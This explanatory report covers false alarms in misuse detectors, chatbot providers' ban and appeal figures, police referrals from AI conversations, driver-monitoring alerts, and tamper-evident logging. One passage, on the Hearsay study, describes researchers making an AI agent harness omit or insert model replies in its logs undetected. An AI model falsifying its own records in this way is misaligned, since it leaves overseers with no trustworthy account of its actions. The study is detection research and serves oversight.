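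The rule compares a visit only with doing nothing, so taken literally it would send the police to all 101,000 flagged people, because 0.9 percent is more than 0.4 percent. But the service can also review the accounts first. Skipping the review would reach 90 more planners but cause about 99,000 more needless visits, or 1,100 for each extra planner, which is not worth it at a ratio of 250. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, reviewing first and then visiting the remaining 1,810 people is the best of these policies for any ratio between about 1.2 and 1,100. People who disagree a lot about the ratio could therefore still agree on the policy.

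There are good objections to using the rule this way. A false alarm harms an innocent person for the benefit of others, which a simple sum of harms and benefits ignores. A police visit can end in injury, and the harms change with scale, since 100,000 visits would keep the police from other work. A ratio will not persuade someone who thinks the police should never visit people because of what they typed to a chatbot. The rule is still useful because whoever sets the threshold has to state how many innocent people they would accept acting against to stop one guilty person.

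Car safety testers already ask for fewer false alarms where the response is more drastic. *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, suggests at most one false alert in 20 hours of driving for distraction, one in 200 hours for sleep, and one in 1,000 hours for an unresponsive driver, when the car may brake to a stop by itself. The tradeoff is more missed cases, with a suggested detection rate of 80 percent for most long distractions but 40 percent for sleep. Drowsiness is an exception, with a false alert allowed every two hours, perhaps because it is hard to measure. These values are guidance, and a car can fall short of them and still pass.

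### Reading the ban and appeal figures

Real services seldom publish the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule. Anthropic comes closer than most. For the first half of 2026, it reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The percentages in the table are calculated from these rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
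|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither figure in the last row, 11 percent or 0.4 percent, is the error rate for bans. The 11 percent covers only people who appealed, and they are not typical. Someone who is sure of their innocence and needs the account has more reason to appeal than a spammer with 50 other accounts. Using 0.4 percent as the error rate assumes that every ban nobody appealed was correct, and that is about 96.5 percent of bans. Many wrongly banned people probably open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users have to log in to the banned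 account to reach the appeal form, which may deter a few more.

If the only wrongful bans were the ones Anthropic overturned, there were 42,000. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were 1.2 million. Both estimates are uncertain because reviewers can wrongly uphold or overturn a ban, and some appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year.

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose about eightfold and the number overturned about 25-fold. Users appealed at about the same rate, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. This could be because Anthropic made more mistakes, perhaps in one large batch, or because its reviewers became more lenient.

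The grounds for the reported bans may have changed as well. In its reports for late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy. From its report for late 2025 onwards, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. A ban for opening an account in an unsupported region is not evidence of how well a classifier recognises misuse, so readers would need separate figures for each ground to judge the classifiers.

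#### Other providers

OpenAI's figures allow even less analysis. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but no totals for bans or appeals. The company also files data under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Because the total includes warnings, nobody can use it to calculate a rate of wrongful bans.

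OpenAI has mistakenly shut out other users besides the researcher with the Samsung television. Pulsetic's service-fault record, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), shows that OpenAI restored a number of incorrectly suspended users in under three hours on 5 June 2026. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation, and support staff later confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. If the complaint is right, some wrongful bans are counted as failed appeals. A bulk restoration might never appear in appeal figures.

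Social media companies and other online platforms in the EU overturned about 30 percent of 165 million contested decisions in two years, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Anthropic's much lower figure of 11 percent is not evidence that it makes fewer mistakes, because most of the platforms' decisions probably concerned single posts. *DSA appeals*, an analysis of the filings for late 2025, also warns that services define a complaint in different ways.

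Better data may come from regulation. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Services in that tier must undergo independent audits every year.

#### Estimating the real error rate

An audit could estimate the rate of wrongful bans by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose reviewers who had no part in the original decisions examine 2,000 bans and find 60 mistakes. The estimated rate is 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.75 points. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 260,000 to 430,000 wrongful ones. Mixing in some accounts that were never banned, and hiding which are which, would help because a reviewer who knows that a colleague banned someone may look for reasons to agree.

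Finding the misses is harder. In the earlier example, the detector overlooks 100 planners among almost 100 million unflagged users. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would almost certainly include none of those planners. Finding none would show only that missed planners probably make up less than 0.03 percent of unflagged users, which still allows for 30,000 of them. Random sampling works for common misuse such as spam, but for rare misuse auditors can draw more heavily from accounts that scored just below the threshold and correct for the uneven sampling. They can also have testers pose as planners and count how many the detector catches, although testers may not write as real planners do.

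Both audits require someone to read lawful users' conversations. Two thousand accounts is a small number compared with the 101,000 in the example, and a provider probably could not learn its error rate without reading some of these conversations.

### Why drivers switch warnings off

The most sensitive setting may protect fewer people than a less sensitive one, because annoyed drivers can often switch the warning off. If a system catches 90 percent of long glances away from the road but 30 percent of drivers disable it, it catches 63 percent overall, assuming those drivers look away as often as the rest. If a less sensitive version catches 75 percent and only 5 percent of drivers disable it, it catches 71 percent overall.

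Careful drivers hear far fewer alerts, but they have the most reason to be annoyed because a larger share of their alerts are false. Suppose a car meets Euro NCAP's guidance, with an 80 percent detection rate and one false alert in 20 hours. For a driver who takes a dangerously long look away twice an hour, 97 percent of the alerts are real, compared with 44 percent for a driver who does so once in 20 hours.

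Surveys suggest that false alarms matter, although how much varies widely between systems. Automotive Fleet reports that researchers checked a group of Hondas and found lane departure warning turned off in two-thirds of them, but forward collision warning off in only one. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* describes a survey in which 53 percent of truck drivers considered frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

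Camera-based attention warnings have done better in at least one case. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports on a survey of nearly 3,500 owners of Subarus with driver-monitoring cameras. Most said they sometimes got false alarms, but 87 percent kept the system on for most or all of their drives. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* reports that only 4 percent had turned it off in their settings, mainly because it alerted them too often and annoyed them. Other brands may fare worse. Highways News' *UK drivers likely to shut off ‘intrusive’ EU-mandated features* describes a consumer magazine's test of six new cars, in which Leapmotor and MG gave the most trouble with false distraction alerts.

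Some alerts that drivers report as false are correct by the system's own standard. Many Subaru owners complained of alerts while changing lanes. The system gives no alert when the indicator is on, so IIHS thinks these drivers had probably looked over their shoulder without indicating. Euro NCAP defines a false alert as one that does not match the manufacturer's own definition of distraction. An alert for a long look at the heating controls can be correct under that definition and still make a driver want to turn the system off. A manufacturer that wants drivers to keep the system on has to count the alerts drivers find pointless as well as the ones engineers call false.

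Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) deals with this partly by making the system harder to switch off. To earn points, the system must be on at the start of every journey, and a single short push of a button must not disable it. But if the car also responds in other ways, such as braking earlier for a distracted driver, it may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. That seems a sensible compromise, because the driver gets fewer warnings but keeps some of the protection.

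### Error rates that differ between groups

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of one group and 0.3 percent of another, members of the second group are three times as likely to be flagged by mistake.

Gaze tracking appears to be less accurate for some racial groups than for others. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) tested five models that estimate where a person is looking from an ordinary image. On the main dataset, the average error was 9.8 to 10.7 degrees for people the researchers labelled Caucasian and 10.7 to 12.3 degrees for those they labelled Afro-American. All five models did worse on the second group, which supplied under 7 percent of the images. Differences between men and women were mostly smaller.

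Giving the under-represented groups more weight in training did not reliably help. One such method cut the gap between these two groups from 1.5 to 0.7 degrees in one model, but another widened it from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees in a different model. Akgül and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few images cannot make up for their poor lighting or low contrast.

The study used research models and ordinary photographs. Many cars use infrared cameras mounted close to the driver, so the gaps in a car could be smaller or larger. A gap of a degree or so matters only when the driver is looking near the edge of a monitored area. The study is a reason to test cars for unequal errors, but it does not show that any car on sale has them.

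Current testing would probably not show whether a system gives some groups of drivers more false alarms than others. Euro NCAP rightly requires driver monitoring to work for all skin types and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. But its guidance on measuring false alarms suggests as few as one test subject for each range of skin tones and each range of eyelid openings. If the one dark-skinned subject gets more false alarms, nobody can tell whether skin tone or something else about that person is the cause. The suggested driving time is also short, at 60 to 200 hours in total. If the target is one false alarm in 1,000 hours, a system with five times that rate would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through 200 hours without one.

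AI providers could check their classifiers for the same problem by auditing bans separately for each language or country. Anthropic's half-yearly totals do not include this breakdown. Auditors would need about 750 bans from each group to distinguish reliably between a wrongful-ban rate of 3 percent in one and 6 percent in another.

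## Choosing what happens after an alarm

An AI provider, carmaker or employer can respond to an alarm with anything from a short warning to a call to the police. These responses differ in the evidence they need, how quickly they must happen and how fully they can be undone.

### Six responses

The table lists six responses, from the mildest to the most severe. The requirements are rules of thumb.

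| Response | Evidence it needs | How fast it has to come | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | One reading or message that looks risky | Within seconds | It ends by itself |
| Reduced function | Several weak signs or one strong one | Before the next request | Restore the function |
| Temporary lockout | Repeated or serious violations | Within minutes, but in a moving car only once the driver has control | It expires, though the user has lost the time |
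| Ban | A violation that a person has confirmed | Within hours if the misuse is continuing | Restore the account, its data and any credit |
| Notice to an employer | A confirmed violation involving the employer's tools, and proof of who was using them | Usually within days | Send a correction, which may come after a dismissal |
| Referral to the police | Signs of serious harm to others that trained staff have examined | Within hours if the danger is near | Send a correction, which cannot reverse a police visit or an arrest |

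Large services can't always meet these standards. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so many banned users probably don't have a person look at their case until they appeal.

A provider can combine several responses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes how OpenAI responds when someone tries to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. A warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the person towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, except for specialist support. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities. This sequence seems sensible because a wrongly flagged user loses access for only a day, and someone who has not yet found any material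 has a reason to stop.

Limiting what a system will do for a user is the easiest restriction to reverse, but the user may not notice it. OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT share potentially harmful information more cautiously if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. A crime novelist might then get vague answers about weapons and not know there was a restriction to complain about. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user fixates on violence, which the user will at least notice, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

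A ban works best when the user depends on the model to do harm, as with a fraudster who needs it to write thousands of messages. It does much less against someone who plans to shoot a former partner, which doesn't require a chatbot. The person also learns from the ban that somebody has noticed, and the provider can no longer see what they write. If the provider bans such a user and tells nobody, it protects its own service more than the possible victim.

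Telling an employer makes sense when an employee misuses a work account, because the employer can question the employee and find out whether someone stole the password. It is hard to justify for a personal account, because the provider would reveal private conversations to an employer who can fire the user but can do little to prevent violence.

Parents are better placed to help a teenager. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since July 2026 alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The company is working on similar alerts for paused accounts.

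### How a conversation reaches the police

In a referral, a provider chooses to report a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes that decision. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alarm, find a violation or pass the case on. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk.

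OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible, so staff can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time.

OpenAI handles suicide risk differently from threats to others. ChatGPT directs the user to crisis services and people they trust, and OpenAI does not report the user to the police, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO. The distinction is hard to apply to a user who threatens to kill someone else and then themselves.

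Anthropic's support documents allow it to disclose user data without a court order in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death, if prompt disclosure may prevent it.

### What the figure of 200 referrals means

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises the post. OpenAI stated that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September, but gave no outcomes, locations or figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI also did not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals.

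Without a baseline, even a large rise would be hard to interpret. Users might be making more threats, or OpenAI might have improved its detection or lowered its standard for calling the police.

The figure does show that OpenAI usually makes the first contact. Government agencies sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. They had sent ten in the previous half-year, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those. In the other nine cases, the company may have found no matching account or may not have accepted that there was an emergency.

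OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who is accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, apparently the one involving the former Goldman Sachs analyst described below.

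OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then a new one every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country.

The report would be much more useful if it included what the police found. Suppose the police reported back on 180 of 200 referrals and found that in 60 cases the person had taken steps towards an attack, in 90 the person had been venting, and in 30 the reviewer had misread fiction or a joke. Readers would then know that a third of these referrals involved a real plan, and could debate whether that justified the other 120. If the report also gave the time from the first flag to the referral, readers could judge whether OpenAI was acting fast enough. The police would have to cooperate, since OpenAI cannot normally find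 out by itself what happened after a referral.

### Two arrests in Florida

The analyst, then 25, worked for Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach. His relationship with a 21-year-old woman ended in March 2026. According to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, which cites court documents and the Palm Beach Post, he told ChatGPT he would kill her "by the end of this month". He also described waiting at her gym with weapons. He was also threatening her directly, using temporary phone numbers because she had blocked him.

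OpenAI gave two months of his messages to the FBI. According to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), the FBI passed them to the county sheriff about six days before deputies arrested him on 29 May. Before the arrest, detectives compared the chats with screenshots of his texts to the woman and concluded that the threat was credible. Goldman Sachs dismissed him in June after learning of the charges.

He pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking. In August the judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or own guns. The judge said he had accepted the deal only because the woman had agreed to it. The man's lawyer called the events a mental health episode and said his client had not owned any guns.

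This case is good evidence that a referral can help the police deal with a real threat, because the suspect's texts to the victim corroborate the chats. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented a murder, since the suspect might never have attacked her, and her screenshots of the texts might have been enough for an arrest. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the intervention "plausibly prevented harm", which is a fair description but does not mean that prevention was proven.

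The timing is less reassuring. If he wrote the threat in March, as Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports, the deadline he had set passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff received the messages. Public accounts do not show how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

The second arrest followed much faster. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises a local report based on the arrest record. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers alerted the police. Deputies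 arrested her at home before the end of the month. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

According to the sheriff, the woman said she used Claude like a diary. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot conversation qualifies. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the case by 5 October.

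The referral in this case led to an arrest within days. The woman's own messages are the only published evidence of her intentions, so it is unclear whether she would have attacked anyone. The referral may still have been right, because the messages named a target and mentioned a new gun, and the reviewers could not wait to find out whether she meant it. But Anthropic had no say in whether deputies arrested her or instead visited her and arranged treatment.

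### When the provider did not call

Two lawsuits accuse OpenAI of doing too little. In one, filed in California, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The complaint says staff reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Doe also reported him to OpenAI, which she says called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police later arrested the man, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

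If the allegations are true, the alarm worked but the human review failed. They would also show the risk of assuming that restored accounts were flagged by mistake, since some of their users may be dangerous.

Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The litigation could reveal what OpenAI knew before the attack and when. Proof that staff had seen clear warnings would not establish that a referral to the police would have prevented the shooting, because the police would also have needed to identify the user, have legal grounds to act and act in time.

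These cases can't be used to estimate how often referral works, because they aren't a representative sample. The arrests made the news because the police acted, and the lawsuits because someone had already been harmed. The public rarely hears about referrals that led police to a confused teenager or a novelist, or about users whom reviewers rightly left alone.

### What the law permits and requires

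The US Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from disclosing the content of their users' messages, but makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may, but does not have to, give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the agency needs the messages without delay. The exception covers only disclosure to government agencies, so it does not clearly permit a provider to send the messages to the person under threat. Congress passed the act in 1986 with messages between people in mind, and courts may disagree about how it applies to chatbots.

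US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the child-protection centre NCMEC once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. According to OpenAI, a report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child.

The duty to report child sexual abuse images is easier to apply than a duty to report threats would be. Such an image is normally illegal whatever the user intended, whereas a violent sentence could be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel. If legislators required providers to report threats, a body like NCMEC would also be needed to sort the reports before the police receive them. Otherwise, providers that feared penalties could send the police every doubtful conversation.

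Providers also face comparisons with therapists. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient seriously threatens. Depending on the circumstances, that can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

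The comparison is only partly convincing. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at an AI company reads a stranger's messages after the fact. But the reviewer may have months of conversations, which is more than a patient reveals in an hour a week. A legal duty to act would be most reasonable where trained staff have concluded that a threat is serious. It would be much harder to defend if a classifier's alarm were enough to trigger it, because almost all such alarms are false when few users are planning harm. The Tarasoff case also shows that referring a threat to the police may not be enough, since the police knew about the student but the victim did not.

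The EU has gone further than the US. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. This covers a private conversation with a chatbot only if the law treats the chatbot as a hosting service.

### Published criteria or private judgement

A provider could publish exactly what leads to a referral, or leave the decision to its staff. OpenAI is in between, publishing the phrase "imminent and credible" but not the structured criteria its staff use to assess risk.

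Publishing the rules for reporting users to the police would let users know what could get them reported, and would help auditors check whether reviewers treat similar cases alike. At present, outsiders may need a subpoena to learn how a company handles threats. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, and prosecutors subpoenaed its policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The subpoena also covers a shooting at Florida State University.

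The risk that dangerous people would learn to stay just below the threshold is a good reason to keep lists of suspicious words secret, but a weaker reason to hide the general standard. Someone who avoids naming a target or a date to stay below the threshold also gets less help from the model in planning an attack. The two people arrested in Florida also don't seem to have been wording their messages to avoid review.

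The better argument for discretion is that no short rule fits every case. A rule that required a target, a weapon and a time would cover a user who writes that he has a gun and will shoot his manager on Friday, but it would miss one who spends six weeks praising past school shooters and hints that everyone will soon know his name. A looser rule that covered the second user might also cover a student writing a thesis on school shootings, and someone has to read the conversations to tell the two apart.

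Providers should publish the factors they consider, with invented examples of cases they would and would not refer. Trained staff should weigh these factors and write down their reasons. An independent reviewer could then check a sample of decisions, including decisions not to call the police. These steps matter because providers have a stronger incentive to avoid missing an attacker than to avoid a mistaken referral. If a provider misses an attacker, it may face grieving families in court, whereas a mistaken referral mostly harms the user.

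### Notice and appeal

OpenAI reviews users' appeals against enforcement decisions. Its policy states that most enforcement, including bans for violence, takes place directly between the company and the user. But an appeal is unlikely to help someone who does not know what they did wrong. The researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" could guess that the television project was the reason, but a user with hundreds of varied conversations might not know which one led to the ban. A useful notice would identify the conversation and the rule, unless this would help a criminal avoid detection.

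OpenAI's policy lets banned users challenge the decision, but does not describe a way for people threatened by a user to challenge a decision to leave that user's account open. Providers could let someone who has reported a threat ask for a second review, without showing them the user's conversations.

A provider can reasonably refer a user to the police without warning them first, because a dangerous user who was warned could destroy evidence or attack sooner. But OpenAI's policy does not promise to tell users afterward either, so someone the police investigate and clear might never learn that the police have their private conversations on file.

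Notifying users after a delay would help. For example, a provider could tell a user about a referral to the police 90 days after making it, unless the police gave a specific reason to wait longer. OpenAI already has a policy on notifying users about government requests for their data, and it could extend that policy to disclosures it makes on its own initiative.

Providers can also reduce the damage from a mistaken referral by giving the police enough context. In the Goldman Sachs case, the deputy saw only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint. Replies can change the meaning of a message, for example if ChatGPT has just asked the user to continue a scene in the murderer's voice. A provider that later discovers a referral was mistaken should tell the police immediately, because they may still be acting on it.

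## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

A ban, a dismissal or a crash can lead to a dispute months later. An investigator, court or insurer who was not there then has to work out what the log shows and whether it is reliable.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose a partially automated delivery van hits a parked car. The driver says the van gave no warning, but the employer says the driver ignored one, so the insurer asks for the log.

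The log has to identify the driver as well as the van, because several people may drive the same van. Its timestamps also have to match those of other devices, such as a dashcam that recorded the impact. Otherwise, a warning that came too late could appear to have come in time.

The log needs to include the software version and settings. An update after the crash may have changed the timing of the warnings, so an engineer who tested the van a month later could be testing a different system.

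The record should also separate the software's decisions from what the driver saw and heard. An entry that reads "warning issued" may mean only that the software sent a command to a speaker that the driver had silenced. The driver's response, such as braking or pressing a button, should have its own timestamped entry. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that common logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient because many failures arise in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. For the same reason, logs of military targeting decisions should record what the approver saw on screen.

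Even a log with all of this is weak evidence if the employer could have edited it after the crash.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function calculates a short fingerprint of each log entry. Unlike the hashes that AI providers use to match images, this fingerprint changes completely after even a small edit. Each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, which is used to calculate the entry's own fingerprint.

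A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding 7 times the van's speed, and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Speed at the warning | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 km/h | 0 (none) | 29 |
| 2 | 61 km/h | 29 | 14 |
| 3 | 48 km/h | 14 | 78 |

The speed limit was 50, so the employer changes the recorded speed from 61 to 49. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 30, but entry 3 still contains 14. The employer can correct that too, but then the fingerprint of entry 3 becomes 26 instead of 78, and a fourth entry would contain the wrong number. Each correction creates a mismatch in the next entry, through to the end of the log.

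With a two-digit fingerprint, about one change in a hundred would go undetected by chance. A real function such as SHA-256 covers the whole entry, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

But an employer who controls the log can recalculate every fingerprint to the end, and the result, 29, 30 and 26, is a valid chain. Only someone outside the company who holds the original 78 can show that the log has changed. *BioFirewall (2026)*, a paper on biosecurity screening software, acknowledges that an administrator could rewrite its own log from any point. The administrator could also cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. The outside party should therefore keep the number of entries as well as the latest fingerprint.

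The copy protects only the records made before it was sent. If the employer sends the insurer a fingerprint every midnight and the crash happens at ten in the morning, the employer has 14 hours to rewrite the record before the next one is due. Sending a fingerprint every few minutes would add very little data, since a SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes. The insurer can store the fingerprints without seeing the drivers' routes.

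### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects log entries after they are written, but it does not detect entries that were false when written or never written at all. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents. An agent acts through a harness, a program that passes instructions between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

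Logs can have gaps even when no one is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model tries to use several tools at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. For one of the models tested, 19 of 28 run logs were missing replies rejected for this or a similar reason.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues changed one thing in each of 115 logs, two AI models detected about half of the changes. A third model flagged 85 percent of the altered logs but also 42 percent of the untouched ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37 percent of the changes.

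Comparing the log with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better. In one test, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. A second source is often available when monitoring people too. For example, a chatbot's log of the emails it sent can be compared with the mail server's records, and a pistol's shot log with the casings on the ground.

A second source can disprove a claim more easily than it can prove one. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, and the mail server shows that the email went out. But a separate server that should hold the formal approval has no record of one. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, an auditor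 would need an independent record of every email and an approval for each.

If the approval server had lost its log for that hour, the auditor could not reach either conclusion. Zhao would report that email as undecidable and name the missing record, since the approval may have existed even if the damaged log doesn't show it. The example is invented and the method untested, but the distinction matters for operators because an employer shouldn't be able to discipline a driver over gaps in the employer's own log.

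### Crash recorders and data sent to the maker

A car's event data recorder stores in the car itself readings from around the time of a collision. A connected car can also send data to its manufacturer, which decides what to collect and how long to keep it.

| | Event data recorder | Data sent to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Speed, braking and similar readings around a collision | Whatever the maker chooses, possibly including video |
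| Where the data are | In the car | On the maker's servers |
| What outsiders know about it | The type of data, from technical rules | Often only what the maker discloses |
| Main weakness | Shows little of what led up to the crash | Investigators may depend on a company with a stake in the case |

On a draft form in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2024), manufacturers must state what triggers a vehicle's recorder, how it withstands a severe impact and how to retrieve the data. They must also give the accuracy and the number of samples per second for each reading. These details matter in a dispute. For example, if the recorder stores speed twice a second, a car at 120 km/h travels about 17 metres between readings.

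Because the EU recorder may not identify the car, an investigator has to document which car the data came from.

Data sent to the maker can be much richer and can survive even if the car is destroyed, but everyone else may have to ask the maker for the evidence.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a couple beside their parked truck in Key Largo, Florida, killing the 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver said he had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

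Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. When the server confirmed receipt, the car automatically marked its copy for deletion. This left Tesla with the only copy that was easy to read, even though the police had the wrecked car.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) uses the trial transcripts to trace the search for the snapshot. In May 2019 a police investigator asked Tesla for data in a letter that he said a Tesla lawyer had dictated. He received call logs and the owner's manual, among other things, but not the snapshot. In June he took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. Tesla later told the victims' side that it did not have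 the snapshot.

In October 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation of receipt. According to Electrek, the memory also held the snapshot's file name, its location on the server and its digital fingerprint. The plaintiffs used these details to demand Tesla's server logs, and Tesla produced the file in 2025. The plaintiffs were lucky that the police still had the computers after five years and that nothing had overwritten the traces.

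It is unclear what happened to the file in between. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, but Tesla later said in court that it had always had the data.

Electrek calls this a cover-up. The judge did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, though she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' retrieval costs. Tesla's lawyer described the company's handling as "clumsy". The judge's finding is the safer guide to Tesla's intent, but intent makes little difference to an investigator, because losing track of the only accessible copy obstructs an investigation as effectively as hiding it.

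Both sides used the snapshot at trial. Tesla argued that it showed the driver had time to react. The plaintiffs pointed out that the car had detected a pedestrian about 35 metres away, and that Autopilot gave no urgent warning to take over. The map data also marked the road as restricted for automatic steering. With better access to the data, both sides could have argued from the same facts years earlier, though that would not have settled who was to blame.

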